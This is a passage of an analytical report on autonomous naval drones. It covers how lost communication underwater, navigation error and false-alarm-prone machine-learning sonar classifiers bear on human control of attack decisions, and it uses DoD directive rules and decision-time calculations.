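The 13-minute figure is probably optimistic for a distance of 30 kilometres. Vishwakarma and colleagues say acoustic links reach up to 20 kilometres, and Xu and colleagues themselves give only tens to hundreds of bits per second for the low frequencies that travel furthest. Sound also bounces off the surface and the seabed, so copies of a message arrive at different times and overlap. If two vehicles transmit at once, their messages can collide, which is why the lead vehicle in the research fleet starts every exchange.

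Software can reduce the amount of data a vehicle has to send. In *Above and Below*, robots kept only the sonar pixels that stood out from the background and packed them into rectangles. Sending these took an average of between 0.95 and 3.38 kilobits per second in three settings, which many acoustic modems could handle. But the rectangles are meant to help robots build a shared map, and an officer might not be able to tell a tanker from a landing ship by looking at them.

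### Finding the way without satellites

GPS satellites transmit by radio too, so a vehicle loses GPS when it dives. It then relies on dead reckoning, in which the software estimates the vehicle's position from its last known position and its speed and heading since then. An inertial unit measures turns and acceleration, and a Doppler velocity log measures speed by bouncing sound off the seabed.

Each measurement is slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate. If the error grows to 1% of the distance travelled, a vehicle that has travelled 1,000 nautical miles may be 10 nautical miles (19 kilometres) from its estimated position. Territorial waters can extend 12 nautical miles from a coast, so a vehicle sent to wait just outside them could end up about two nautical miles from shore.

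A vehicle can correct the drift without surfacing. It can measure its distance from acoustic beacons, a method that Vishwakarma and colleagues rate as highly accurate, but somebody has to place the beacons first, and noise or jamming can disrupt them. It can also compare the shape of the seabed with a stored map. This works well over canyons and pipelines but poorly over flat mud, and it is less accurate if the seabed has changed since the survey. A navy operating off a hostile port may have no beacons and only an old map.

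### Surfacing and transmitting

The simplest correction is to surface and take a satellite fix. Ocean gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, already surface now and then to send data by satellite and collect new instructions, as Xu and colleagues describe. But they travel at only 0.25 to 0.5 metres per second, so even a straight climb from 200 metres would take seven to 13 minutes.

Unlike scientific gliders, military vehicles have to hide from an enemy. A hull or mast above the water can show up on radar or on camera, and an enemy can use a radio transmission to take a bearing on the sender. Receiving GPS gives off no signal, but the antenna still has to break the surface. Acoustic messages carry a similar risk, because most modems send sound in all directions and enemy hydrophones can pick it up. The Pentagon's request for a new extra-large UUV accordingly specified that it must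 stay underwater for long periods, as Fletcher reported.

A relay can move some of this risk away from the vehicle. A buoy can carry an acoustic modem below the water and a radio above it, and a docking station on the seabed could recharge a UUV and load new orders through a cable. But someone has to install either one without the enemy noticing. Xu and colleagues also knew of no docking station on the market in 2024.

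Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon, earlier known as Status-6, is an extreme case of a vehicle out of contact. Geist and Lohn (2018) argued in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that because communicating underwater is difficult, the vehicle would need a degree of autonomy that AI had only recently made possible. They described it travelling from the Russian Arctic to the American coast at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, evading defences on the way. At that speed, it would cover its stated maximum range of 10,000 kilometres in about four days.

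### The software on board

Most UUVs do more routine work, and their software follows a fairly standard sequence. Suppose a navy sends one to survey a channel 300 nautical miles away and come back. Before launch, planners load a map, the area to survey and a set of limits, such as the minimum depth of water under the hull and the latest time to turn for home. A program called a global planner then finds a route across the whole map. One common method, A* (pronounced "A star"), divides the map into cells and searches for the chain of cells from start to goal with the lowest total score, which can include distance, energy and danger.

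Once the vehicle is under way, its sensing software turns sonar echoes into a map of the nearby water, often a grid of clear and blocked cells. Sonar is the main sensor because cameras have a short range in murky water. But sonar data are sparse, and an echo that also bounces off the surface or the seabed can look like an object that isn't there.

The planned route soon goes out of date because no map shows a drifting net or another vessel. A local planner keeps reworking the next stretch, out to the limit of the sonar's range, and a controller turns the new path into commands for the propeller and fins. In simpler designs, the planner draws a path as if the vehicle could follow it perfectly, and the controller steers the vehicle as close to it as possible. Vishwakarma and colleagues describe this approach as widely used for work such as pipeline inspection but weak against sudden obstacles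 and rough conditions. Other designs choose the path and the steering together by repeatedly predicting how the vehicle would move under different commands. These adapt better to unexpected conditions but can need more computing power than a small vehicle carries.

The software also checks battery charge, leaks and motor performance against preset limits. Each kind of fault triggers a response that planners must choose before launch, such as slowing down, heading home or surfacing. A research vehicle can surface and send its position to the ship that will collect it. Off a hostile coast, surfacing could let the enemy capture the vehicle, so planners may prefer to let it sink.

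Loss of contact needs a different rule, because a UUV that treated every hour without contact as a fault would never finish a mission. Planners can instead schedule times for it to rise to a shallow depth and listen for messages. If none arrives, it carries on, waits or returns, as the plan specifies. An armed vehicle also needs a rule for its weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons included one for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. If communications failed, such a weapon was not to select new targets itself, but it could still attack those an operator had already selected.

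### Which decisions can wait

Two vessels approaching each other at a combined 20 knots cover 200 metres in about 20 seconds. An acoustic warning sent at that distance would reach an operator 30 kilometres away just as the vessels met, and the reply would arrive 20 seconds too late. The software aboard therefore has to handle collision avoidance, though many other decisions are much less urgent.

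| Decision | Time available | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid another vessel | Seconds | Software |
| Respond to a leak or a failing battery | Seconds to hours | Software, within limits people set |
| Go round a blocked channel | Minutes | Software, within the approved area |
| Look again at a suspected mine | Often days | People, once they have the sonar images |
| Move to a new survey area | Hours or days | People, at the next contact |
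| Attack a moored ship | Often hours or days | People, if the vehicle can make contact |
| Attack a passing ship | Until it moves out of reach | Software under advance authorisation, or people if the vehicle can reach them in time |

Software has to make the steering decisions, and people seldom object, since a good decision to turn or slow down protects everyone nearby. Whether software should decide to attack a passing ship is a much harder question. That decision may be as urgent as responding to a fault on board, and nobody can undo an attack.

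### Surface vessels and jamming

A surface vessel keeps its antenna above the water, so it can hold a satellite link with an operator on another continent and send video throughout its voyage. Ukraine's operators use such links to steer boats into moving ships. Transmitting can still reveal a boat's position, but this matters less than it does for a UUV because radar and cameras can find the boat anyway.

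An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can't pick out the signal. It can also spoof GPS, sending false signals so that the boat's software calculates the wrong position. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), an annotated edition by the analyst who led the drafting of the 2012 version.

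The planners of a UUV mission know roughly when the vehicle will be out of contact, but the enemy chooses when to jam a boat on the surface. A jammer that protects a harbour will probably cut the link on the final approach, just when the operator would be making a last check of the target. But if its designers programmed it to turn round when jammed, the boat may regain its link within minutes. It also still has its cameras, its radar and perhaps a visible coastline to navigate by. A person can therefore return to the decision much sooner than with a UUV that has to climb from deep water and expose itself.

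### Deciding before launch

If nobody can reach a vehicle at the moment of attack, any human judgement about that attack has to come earlier. For a UUV, this usually means authorisation before launch. The software then applies the commander's limits on place, time and target to whatever the vehicle meets.

The 2023 directive requires limits of this kind. An American autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Scharre reads this as a ban on weapons unbounded in time and geography. Since a UUV in deep water can't easily get more input, it would normally have to stop. The requirement may not last, however. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves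 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days.

Even with a time limit on the mission, the information a commander relied on at launch can become outdated. At 5 knots, a UUV takes more than eight days to travel 1,000 nautical miles. If a ceasefire began on the sixth day, or a hospital ship entered the area, the commander might have no way to tell the vehicle.

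Limits on where a vehicle may attack depend on navigation, because the software can only compare the approved area with its estimate of the vehicle's position. Suppose the area is 30 miles wide and the estimate could be wrong by 10 miles. To be sure of staying inside, the vehicle must keep its estimated position at least 10 miles from each edge, which leaves a strip 10 miles wide. Without that margin, it could follow its instructions and still attack outside the area.

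Under the directive, an operator can select "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as a group, but not a general class of vessel. A UUV sent to attack any submarine of a certain class is therefore an autonomous weapon, because nobody has selected the particular submarines it may attack. A commander who selects one flotilla has at least had the chance to weigh evidence about those ships. The directive doesn't apply to mines, presumably including torpedo-carrying mines such as Hammerhead, so these limits might not cover a mine that a UUV lays.

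### Telling the vehicle to wait

A navy might avoid the problem by instructing the vehicle to hold fire until it has surfaced and received permission. This can work well for stationary targets. A UUV could photograph a moored warship, withdraw a few miles, raise an antenna at night and send the picture, and officers could spend a day studying it. Holding fire also works against moving targets if the navy accepts that many will get away, so the physics of seawater does not force a navy to let its vehicles attack without permission.

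Surfacing to ask for a decision is a bigger problem when the target is moving. Climbing, connecting, sending a picture and waiting for an answer might take a quarter of an hour. A ship at 15 knots travels nearly four nautical miles in that time, and a slow UUV may never catch up. Surfacing near a warship also exposes the vehicle to a crew with the radar, sonar and weapons to detect and attack it.

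Sending the vehicle a short order is much easier than getting a picture from it. In *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, operators could already abort a mission by sound, and the researchers planned to add orders to surface and to loiter. A navy could do the same, but it would need a friendly transmitter within acoustic range. Low-frequency radio could carry a recall order from much further away if the vehicle had a suitable antenna and was close enough to the surface when the order came.

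A recall order helps only when someone ashore has a reason to send it. It could stop a UUV after a ceasefire, but not one whose software had misidentified a ferry as a landing ship, because nobody ashore would know about the ferry. To catch that error, a person has to see what the vehicle has found, so the vehicle must transmit data, which may reveal its position.

Under the proposal, a navy can keep a person in the loop underwater if it accepts that its vehicles will miss some targets and be detected more often. Lost contact therefore does not make autonomous attack unavoidable. Navies will be most tempted to rely on advance authorisation instead when a hidden vehicle is hunting moving ships, because these drawbacks are greatest then.

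## How machines identify targets at sea, and how they get it wrong

A UUV that hunts moving ships under advance authorisation can keep to its commander's limits only if its software can identify the ships those limits cover. Nobody can correct its mistakes while it is out of contact.

### Sonar, radar and cameras

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up engines, pumps and cavitation, the hiss of bubbles forming and collapsing around a propeller. If a four-bladed propeller turns twice a second, the hiss rises and falls about eight times a second, and this rhythm helps an analyst work out the type of vessel. Passive sonar doesn't reveal the listener because it emits no sound, but a single hydrophone can't easily distinguish a quiet ship nearby from a loud one far away.

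Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. An echo that returns after 20 seconds came from an object about 15 kilometres away. This works even on a silent submarine, but the pulse reveals the sender's presence to anyone listening. Stray echoes are a bigger problem in shallow water. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) reports an average error in direction of 1.93 degrees in water 100 metres deep and 1.52 degrees in water 1,000 metres deep. The difference is only about 70 metres at a range of 10 kilometres.

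Radar and long-range cameras work above the surface. Radar gives a ship's position, speed and rough size, even at night, but a trawler and a patrol boat of the same length can look much alike on it. A camera can show guns, a flag or people on deck unless darkness, fog or spray hides them. Many ships also broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). But a crew can switch AIS off, and Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026), in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, warn that it does not record every vessel.

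### Detecting, classifying and identifying

Once a sensor has detected an object, the object has to be classified and then identified. Classifying it means putting it in a category, such as submarine or trawler. Identifying it, in the strict sense, means establishing which vessel it is, or at least whose. Software can classify a vessel correctly without identifying it. Greece and Turkey both operate German-designed Type 209 submarines, so recognising a Type 209 would not establish which navy it belonged to.

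Sweden's long search for foreign submarines shows how hard each step can be. In *Confirmed submarine in the Stockholm archipelago* (2014), the Swedish Armed Forces gave one observation their highest grade, "confirmed submarine", but said they could not determine the intruder's nationality. The Moscow Times reported in *Sweden Spent $2M Hunting for Nonexistent ‘Russian Sub’* (2019) that a Swedish newspaper had found that the navy had been chasing a broken buoy, and that radio signals thought to be Russian were Sweden's own.

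Classification also takes time. The Oslo peace research institute PRIO describes a recording from a 1982 submarine hunt in which a comment at 17:50 reports a "probable submarine". Ten minutes later, the sonar operator calls it a "certain submarine", and specialists later agreed with him. A captain forced to decide at 17:50 would have had to act on the less certain judgement.

### What machine learning adds

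Engineers once chose the features that sonar software should look for, such as particular tones. With machine learning, they give the software many labelled recordings and let it find the useful features. The software usually turns each recording into a spectrogram, a picture that plots pitch against time and shows loudness as brightness. A neural network then adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. The trained network can monitor many hydrophones continuously.

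Models that identify ships by sound can appear very accurate. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained a model built on 300,000 hours of speech, using DeepShip, a collection of recordings of 265 ships off western Canada. The model distinguished cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs with over 99% accuracy, and with almost 96% accuracy from just one second of sound.

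But scores like these can be misleading. If researchers divide recordings at random, the same ship can appear in both the training and the test data, and the network can do well by recognising that ship without learning what tankers, for example, have in common. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by keeping all recordings of a ship in the same set. Its network's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on DeepShip and from 89% to 42% on another Canadian collection, VTUAD, where guessing among the five categories would score about 20%. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) reports 96.6% on VTUAD, but the collection's published split has the same ships in both sets, so much of that score may come from recognising familiar vessels.

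Testing the software in a different sea is more informative. Huang's group took networks trained on the Canadian ships and tested them on passenger ships recorded off Spain. Conventional networks recognised 53–70% of the full recordings, while the speech-based model recognised 97%, or 80% when it had only five seconds of sound. This is encouraging, but the test used only 30 recordings, all of passenger ships. A model that labelled too many ships as passenger ships would have scored well, and the test could not measure how often it would mistake a tanker for one.

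Recognising an individual ship is harder still. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, trained software to identify known ships from their sound. Its first choice was right about 53% of the time, and its top five included the correct ship about 69% of the time. The test used only ships that had been recorded before, and the software could not identify an enemy submarine that no one had recorded.

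### The sonar test at RIMPAC 2026

In July 2026 the US Navy tested an AI sonar system called SensorMAX at Rim of the Pacific, a multinational exercise near Hawaii. Two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating hydrophones that radio their data to the aircraft. According to the system's maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), a crew could monitor up to eight sonobuoys at once with SensorMAX, twice as many as with older equipment.

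The AI sonar software flagged possible threats for the crew. When it could not classify a sound, operators sent the sound to a ground station, as New Atlas' *US Navy and Lockheed Martin test AI sonar system at RIMPAC 2026* explains. People there labelled the sound, retrained the model in under five minutes and sent an update to the helicopter in flight. A navy could therefore update its software to recognise a newly discovered submarine during a mission, but it could spread a wrong label just as quickly. Lockheed Martin's release describes no check on labels before an update goes out.

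The published results come from the company and contain little detail. Military Times' *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026) relies mainly on the same release, which gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* reports that a Lockheed engineer said initial identification had gone "better than expected". The engineer's only figure for time saved came from an earlier trial against a standard training target, in which the initial detection phase was seven and a half minutes shorter. He had expected to save about five. He did not say how long that phase normally takes, so it is hard to judge how large a saving this is.

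A crew could use those minutes to check a contact for longer before deciding what to do. But a navy may use them to attack sooner, since Lockheed Martin advertises a shorter time from detection to "engagement", meaning attack. The exercise is also weak evidence about false alarms on an ordinary patrol, because the helicopters were searching for a submarine that was taking part, whereas a patrol may encounter hundreds of harmless contacts for every hostile one.

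### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one contact in 1,000 is hostile, and that a classifier catches 95% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless contacts, which is 999. That makes 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or 8.7%. The same calculation as a formula is

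P(hostile | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

A vehicle that attacked at every alarm would attack more than ten harmless contacts for each hostile one. Yet the maker could truthfully call the classifier 99% accurate, because it classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 contacts correctly.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of contacts that are hostile. If one contact in ten were hostile, 91% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. A classifier can therefore do well in an exercise and still produce mostly false alarms on patrol, if hostile contacts are much rarer there.

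Base rates at sea vary widely, even for the simpler question of whether any ship is nearby. Spadon and colleagues examined 908,072 recordings of about 11 minutes each from Atlantic Canada. The share made while AIS showed a ship within 50 kilometres ranged from 0.49% in one recorder deployment to 99.8% in another. If the classifier in the example listened for any ship, about 32% of its alarms would be real in the quietest deployment and nearly all in the busiest. A navy that tuned its software in one place could get far more false alarms in another.

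The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 1%. Elsborg and colleagues' software labelled 2.2% of one-second clips of background noise as tugs, an improvement on 14% in an earlier benchmark. At that rate, it would report about 1,900 tugs a day in an empty sea. A practical system would raise an alarm only after many seconds of consistent detections. This would remove brief errors, but a steady noise that resembled a tug would still trigger false alarms.

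### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the vehicle also carries a camera with the same error rates, and treats a contact as hostile only if the sonar and camera agree. The camera confirms about 90 of the 95 hostile contacts that the sonar caught. If its mistakes are unrelated to the sonar's, it also confirms 1% of the 999 false alarms, or about ten. About 90% of the remaining alarms are then real, but the vehicle misses about ten hostile contacts in every 100, up from five.

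This improvement depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. The table shows what happens if the camera still confirms 95% of the hostile contacts but repeats more of the sonar's false alarms.

| Share of the sonar's false alarms that the camera repeats | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated errors) | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
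| 50% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 100% | 999 | 90 | 8% |

Two sensors or two networks can err for the same reason. Rough weather adds noise to a hydrophone's signal and covers a camera with spray. Two networks trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake about a ship that was not in them. Two hydrophones a few metres apart receive almost the same sound, so their agreement adds little evidence. A camera and a hydrophone are a better pair, since a decoy that imitates a submarine's sound may look nothing like one.

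Submerged UUVs have the greatest need for a second, independent sensor to check a contact, but they are among the vehicles least able to use one without being detected. To check a distant contact with a camera or radar, a UUV would have to surface and risk detection, and an active sonar pulse would also reveal its position.

### Too few recordings of enemy submarines

The seven public collections of underwater sound that Cao and colleagues compare range from 2.8 to 4,521 hours. Most label recordings by type of vessel, and none is a library of hostile submarines. Navies presumably hold secret recordings, but submarines are built to be quiet and their crews avoid being recorded. Researchers can simulate the missing sounds, but a simulation can include only the sounds its designers know about. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) used simulated targets in its experiments and left tests on field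 recordings to future work.

Recording more submarines would help more than recording the same ones for longer. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by only about one. Their best network reached 66.5% accuracy after training on recordings drawn from 3,175 ships. If the trend continued, reaching 90% would take more than nine doublings, or about two million ships, many times the world's merchant fleet. Better methods may well beat that trend, but more data of the same kind probably won't be enough. An enemy may also have only a few dozen submarines to record.

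### Changing water

A ship sounds different depending on the water and its distance, because temperature and salt change the path of sound and high frequencies fade faster than low ones. Elsborg's team divided sound into 96 frequency bands and found that tugs contrasted with background noise across about 60 of them in recordings made within 2 kilometres. When the range extended to 4 kilometres, only about the lowest ten bands remained reliable. The software therefore has much less information for identifying distant ships, even though identifying them early would leave the most time to decide.

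Detection software can also learn the sound of the places where it was trained, which makes it less accurate elsewhere. Spadon and colleagues trained a detector at some listening stations and tested it at others. It scored 0.612 at distinguishing recordings with a ship nearby from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers instead mixed recordings from all the stations, it scored 0.661, so a test in familiar waters would have overstated its performance elsewhere. The detector used only five simple measurements of each recording, so a modern neural network might do better.

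### Decoys, rocks and passing traffic

An enemy can make targets harder to identify. During the Falklands War in 1982, the Argentine submarine San Luis made three attacks without a confirmed hit. According to War on the Rocks, one torpedo struck a decoy that a British ship was towing to imitate a ship's noise. After the submarine's first attack, British forces spent a day dropping depth charges and firing torpedoes, often at false or ambiguous contacts.

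Rocks, animals and harmless vessels can also be mistaken for submarines. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Swedish forces used live ammunition in nine submarine chases in the first part of 1988, and that the two confirmed hits were on rocks shaped like submarines. A Swedish commission later accepted that some sonar detections had been swimming minks, according to Bellamy in *Furry clue in mystery of Baltic prowlers*. The Swedish defence research agency FOI (2018) judged that the propeller noise in another 1982 recording came from a surface vessel, the Amalia, which had a damaged blade. The Swedish Armed Forces' *We are absolutely sure of our conclusion* (2015) explains that an apparent submarine in a photograph was a civilian working ship.

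People made these mistakes, often when they had time to consult others. Software might make fewer, but the SensorMAX results don't compare it with trained operators. Software could also repeat an error much faster if no person is involved. The Swedish analysts could go back to their recordings and photographs and correct the record, but a correction made after a torpedo has hit a ship can't undo the damage.

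Identifying vessels is also harder in busy waters, where their sounds overlap. Hashemi's group trained on recordings with a single vessel within 2 kilometres, yet in about a third of Spadon's recordings with ship traffic, AIS showed three or more vessels within 50 kilometres. A quiet submarine near a fishing fleet would be much harder to pick out than a lone cargo ship. Some differences can't be heard at all, since a merchant ship carrying missiles can sound just like one carrying grain.

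### Surrender and rescue

Even perfect identification would not show whether a ship has surrendered. A ship that surrenders keeps the same engines, hull and radar reflection, so software that compares it with a stored description will still find a match. Signs of surrender include a white flag, a radio message or a crew getting into lifeboats. A camera might pick up some of these, but passive sonar would probably register only that the ship had slowed or stopped.

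A warship picking up survivors presents much the same problem. It may be stationary with small boats alongside, but so may a ship preparing a landing. To tell them apart, an observer might have to know that another ship sank nearby an hour earlier. The law of war also protects ships that have surrendered, but developers have few real cases for training software to recognize surrender. Programming a vehicle to hold fire whenever a target stops or behaves unexpectedly would partly address these problems. An enemy could exploit that rule by stopping on purpose, so the navy would have to accept letting some targets escape.

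### Ships in port

Much of this difficulty disappears if the target is a warship at its berth, because planners know where it is and a commander has time to approve an attack on that particular ship. Alarms are also more reliable where more of the contacts are hostile. If half the contacts in a naval basin were hostile, 99% of the example classifier's alarms would be real. The American boats that struck Bandar Abbas had a fixed target of this kind.

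This is a strong reply to general claims that machines cannot identify targets at sea. The remaining risk is mostly navigation error or outdated information. A hospital ship can take a warship's place overnight. Many ports also put ferries and merchant ships close to naval berths, which again lowers the share of nearby ships that are warships. A camera check on arrival would catch some of these changes, but the vehicle also needs orders to turn back when the ship at the berth does not match the target.

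The reply does not apply to a UUV waiting in a strait for a particular class of submarine to pass. The UUV has no berth or recent photograph to check against, and harmless traffic may greatly outnumber its targets.

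## How much time a person has to decide

Checking a doubtful contact takes time, and an approaching attacker limits how much of it there is. For a defender, decision time is roughly the time the attacker needs to arrive, minus the time the crew needs for everything other than deciding:

decision time = R / v − t₁ − t₂

Here R is the detection range, the distance at which a sensor first picks up the attacker, and v is the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. The crew needs time t₁ to confirm the track, by checking that the contact is real and working out where it is heading. It then needs time t₂ to aim and fire, including the flight of the shell or missile.

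The inputs in the cases below are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship or weapon. Each case assumes that the target ship is stationary and allows 30 seconds to confirm the track and 30 seconds to act.

| Attacker | Detection range | Time to arrival | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat at 35 knots | 5 nautical miles | 514 s (8.6 min) | 454 s (7.6 min) |
| Boat at 35 knots | 1 nautical mile | 103 s | 43 s |
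| Torpedo at 50 knots | 5 km | 194 s | 134 s |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 25 km | 83 s | 23 s |

The 60 seconds matter little against the distant boat, but they take up nearly three-quarters of the missile's flight time. Each second the crew saves on confirming or acting against the missile gives them as much extra time as detecting it 300 metres farther away.

### Range and closing speed

The curve of the Earth limits how far away a ship's radar can detect a low target. From 20 metres above the water, a radar can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away, and a boat 1 metre high from about 22 kilometres, or 12 nautical miles. Waves can hide the boat until it is much closer.

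A crew can often see a boat before they can tell whether it is a threat. Small craft can legally pass close to warships in many waters, and some have no radio to answer a challenge. In a busy strait, a crew might have the boat on radar at 5 nautical miles, among thirty fishing craft, and notice nothing odd until it turns towards the ship at 1 nautical mile. The captain then has 43 seconds to decide instead of seven and a half minutes. Hailing the boat and firing a warning shot could help to show whether it is hostile, but if each took 15 seconds, the captain would have only 13 seconds left to judge the response.

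The ship's own movement also affects how much time there is. If it turned away at 25 knots, the closing speed would fall to 10 knots and the boat would need 30 minutes to cover the same 5 nautical miles. If it carried on towards the boat at 15 knots, the two would meet in six minutes. Turning away harms nobody, so a captain can do it before knowing what the boat is, although a ship at anchor or in a narrow channel may be unable to.

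### Fast attackers

Confirming and acting take the same time however fast the attacker is, so doubling its speed more than halves the decision time. A 70-knot boat at 5 nautical miles would leave 197 seconds to decide, 57% less than the 35-knot boat would. If the crew detects a missile at 25 kilometres, decision time falls to zero at a missile speed of about 417 metres per second, or 1.2 times the speed of sound.

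Some anti-ship missiles are much faster than that. War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning* compares the Exocets that hit the American frigate USS Stark in 1987 with the Russian-made Kalibr, which accelerates to three times the speed of sound before impact. The Exocets took almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, which would leave a crew about a minute to decide under the assumptions used here. A Kalibr could cover that distance in 45 seconds, which is 15 seconds less than the crew would need to respond even with no time spent deciding.

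Real crews can work faster than the assumed 60 seconds. In 2023 and 2024 the American destroyer USS Carney spent nearly eight months shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, launched towards ships in the Red Sea. Its commander, Jeremy Robertson, said that when a ballistic missile was fired, the crew had to detect it, establish that it was inbound and within reach, and make sure that nobody was out on deck. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports him saying that the whole process took nine to 20 seconds. He did not say whether that included the interceptor's flight. CBS News also reported that American crews there often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon.

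Nine seconds may be enough for that decision because very little harmless traffic looks like a ballistic missile diving at a ship. It would be much too short to judge a small boat that could be carrying explosives or a family. The time a person needs therefore depends on how hard the contact is to identify, and at sea the hard ones are mostly slower.

When a crew won't have even a few seconds to decide, it has to decide beforehand. Crews of ships with the Aegis combat system can switch on a mode called Auto-Special, which shoots down incoming warheads under preset rules, according to Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020). The crew then makes its main judgement when it switches the mode on, and has to consider anything that might meet the rules while the mode is running, including a friendly aircraft.

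### Many attackers at once

If five 35-knot boats approach together from 5 nautical miles, the crew still has 454 seconds, but one person judging the boats separately has only about 91 seconds for each. If the crew doesn't notice the boats until they are 1 nautical mile away, that person has less than nine seconds for each.

Even the 91 seconds is available only if the crew can confirm all five tracks at once and fire on all five at once. With one camera and one gun, the crew may need 60 seconds for each boat in turn. Five boats would then take 300 of the 514 seconds, leaving the captain about 43 seconds to decide on each. Eight boats would leave about four seconds each. Nine would need 540 seconds, so the crew could not deal with the ninth in time, however quickly the captain decided.

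The captain could save time by treating the boats as a group. If all five left the same hostile harbour and turned towards the ship together, a single judgement may reasonably cover them. But the captain would then be counting a fishing boat as part of the attack even if it was fleeing the others or just heading the same way.

Adding decision-makers also gives each contact more human attention. Five officers could each take one boat and have the full 454 seconds, if the captain lets them fire without asking. Robertson told reporters that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, who direct the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. However, the five officers would all have to apply the rules of engagement in the same way.

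The pressure on a crew depends on how closely spaced the attackers are, so their total number is a poor guide to it. On 26 December 2023 the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 17 missiles and drones over ten hours, Nieberg reports. Evenly spaced, they would have arrived one every 35 minutes. If all 17 had arrived within five minutes, the crew would have had less than 18 seconds for each. An attacker usually controls this spacing, and software can make it easier to get boats from several harbours to arrive together.

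### Vehicles out of contact

A UUV at 3 knots needs about 333 hours, or 14 days, to travel 1,000 nautical miles. Its operators can use that time to reconsider its orders only while they can contact it. If the UUV stays out of contact throughout, the information behind its orders will be at least two weeks old when the vehicle meets a ship.

The ship's crew may get almost no warning. If the UUV fires a 50-knot torpedo from 5 kilometres away, they have 134 seconds to decide, and only if they hear the launch. If the UUV instead carries its own explosive charge and moves at 3 knots, about walking pace, towards a ship approaching at 15 knots, the closing speed is 18 knots. A crew that detects it at 500 metres has 54 seconds until impact, which is less time than the missile left them and six seconds less than they need to confirm the track and act.

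*Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk by a political scientist who studies military technology, treats higher speed and less human control as separate features of autonomous weapons. An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is slow and operates with little human control.

A long journey can become a danger if nobody can call the vehicle back. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, estimated that Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait at its reported top speed of 70 knots. From near Bermuda it would need more than ten hours. If Russia could not recall it, the Russian and US governments might agree to stop fighting during those hours and still be unable to prevent the explosion.

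When a crewed vessel loses contact, the people aboard can still stop and think. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether a world war had begun. According to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the captain and the political officer both consented to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. The software on an uncrewed vessel could include a rule to wait, but someone would have to foresee the situation and write the rule before the voyage.

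### The pressure to match an opponent's speed

Suppose two armed USVs from opposing navies detect each other at the same moment, and each carries a missile that flies at 300 metres per second. Navy A lets its boat fire after two seconds. Navy B's boat sends a picture ashore and waits 30 seconds for an operator's approval.

If the boats are 3 kilometres apart, A's missile arrives 12 seconds after detection, while B's operator is still studying the picture. At 25 kilometres it takes 85 seconds to arrive, so B's operator can return fire 55 seconds before the impact. The distance at which B just manages to fire before A's missile lands is

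300 × (30 − 2) = 8,400 metres

If B waits for approval at less than 8.4 kilometres, it therefore loses its chance to shoot. Beyond that distance, B can fire back but still loses the advantage of shooting first. A faster missile would increase the distance. If the missile travelled at 900 metres per second, B would have to stay more than 25 kilometres away to be able to fire back.

If B also cuts its delay to two seconds, the two boats are even again, but no person on either side is checking the targets. Navies whose boats must fight at close range face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Both might prefer that each keep the 30-second approval, but neither can safely keep it unless the other does.

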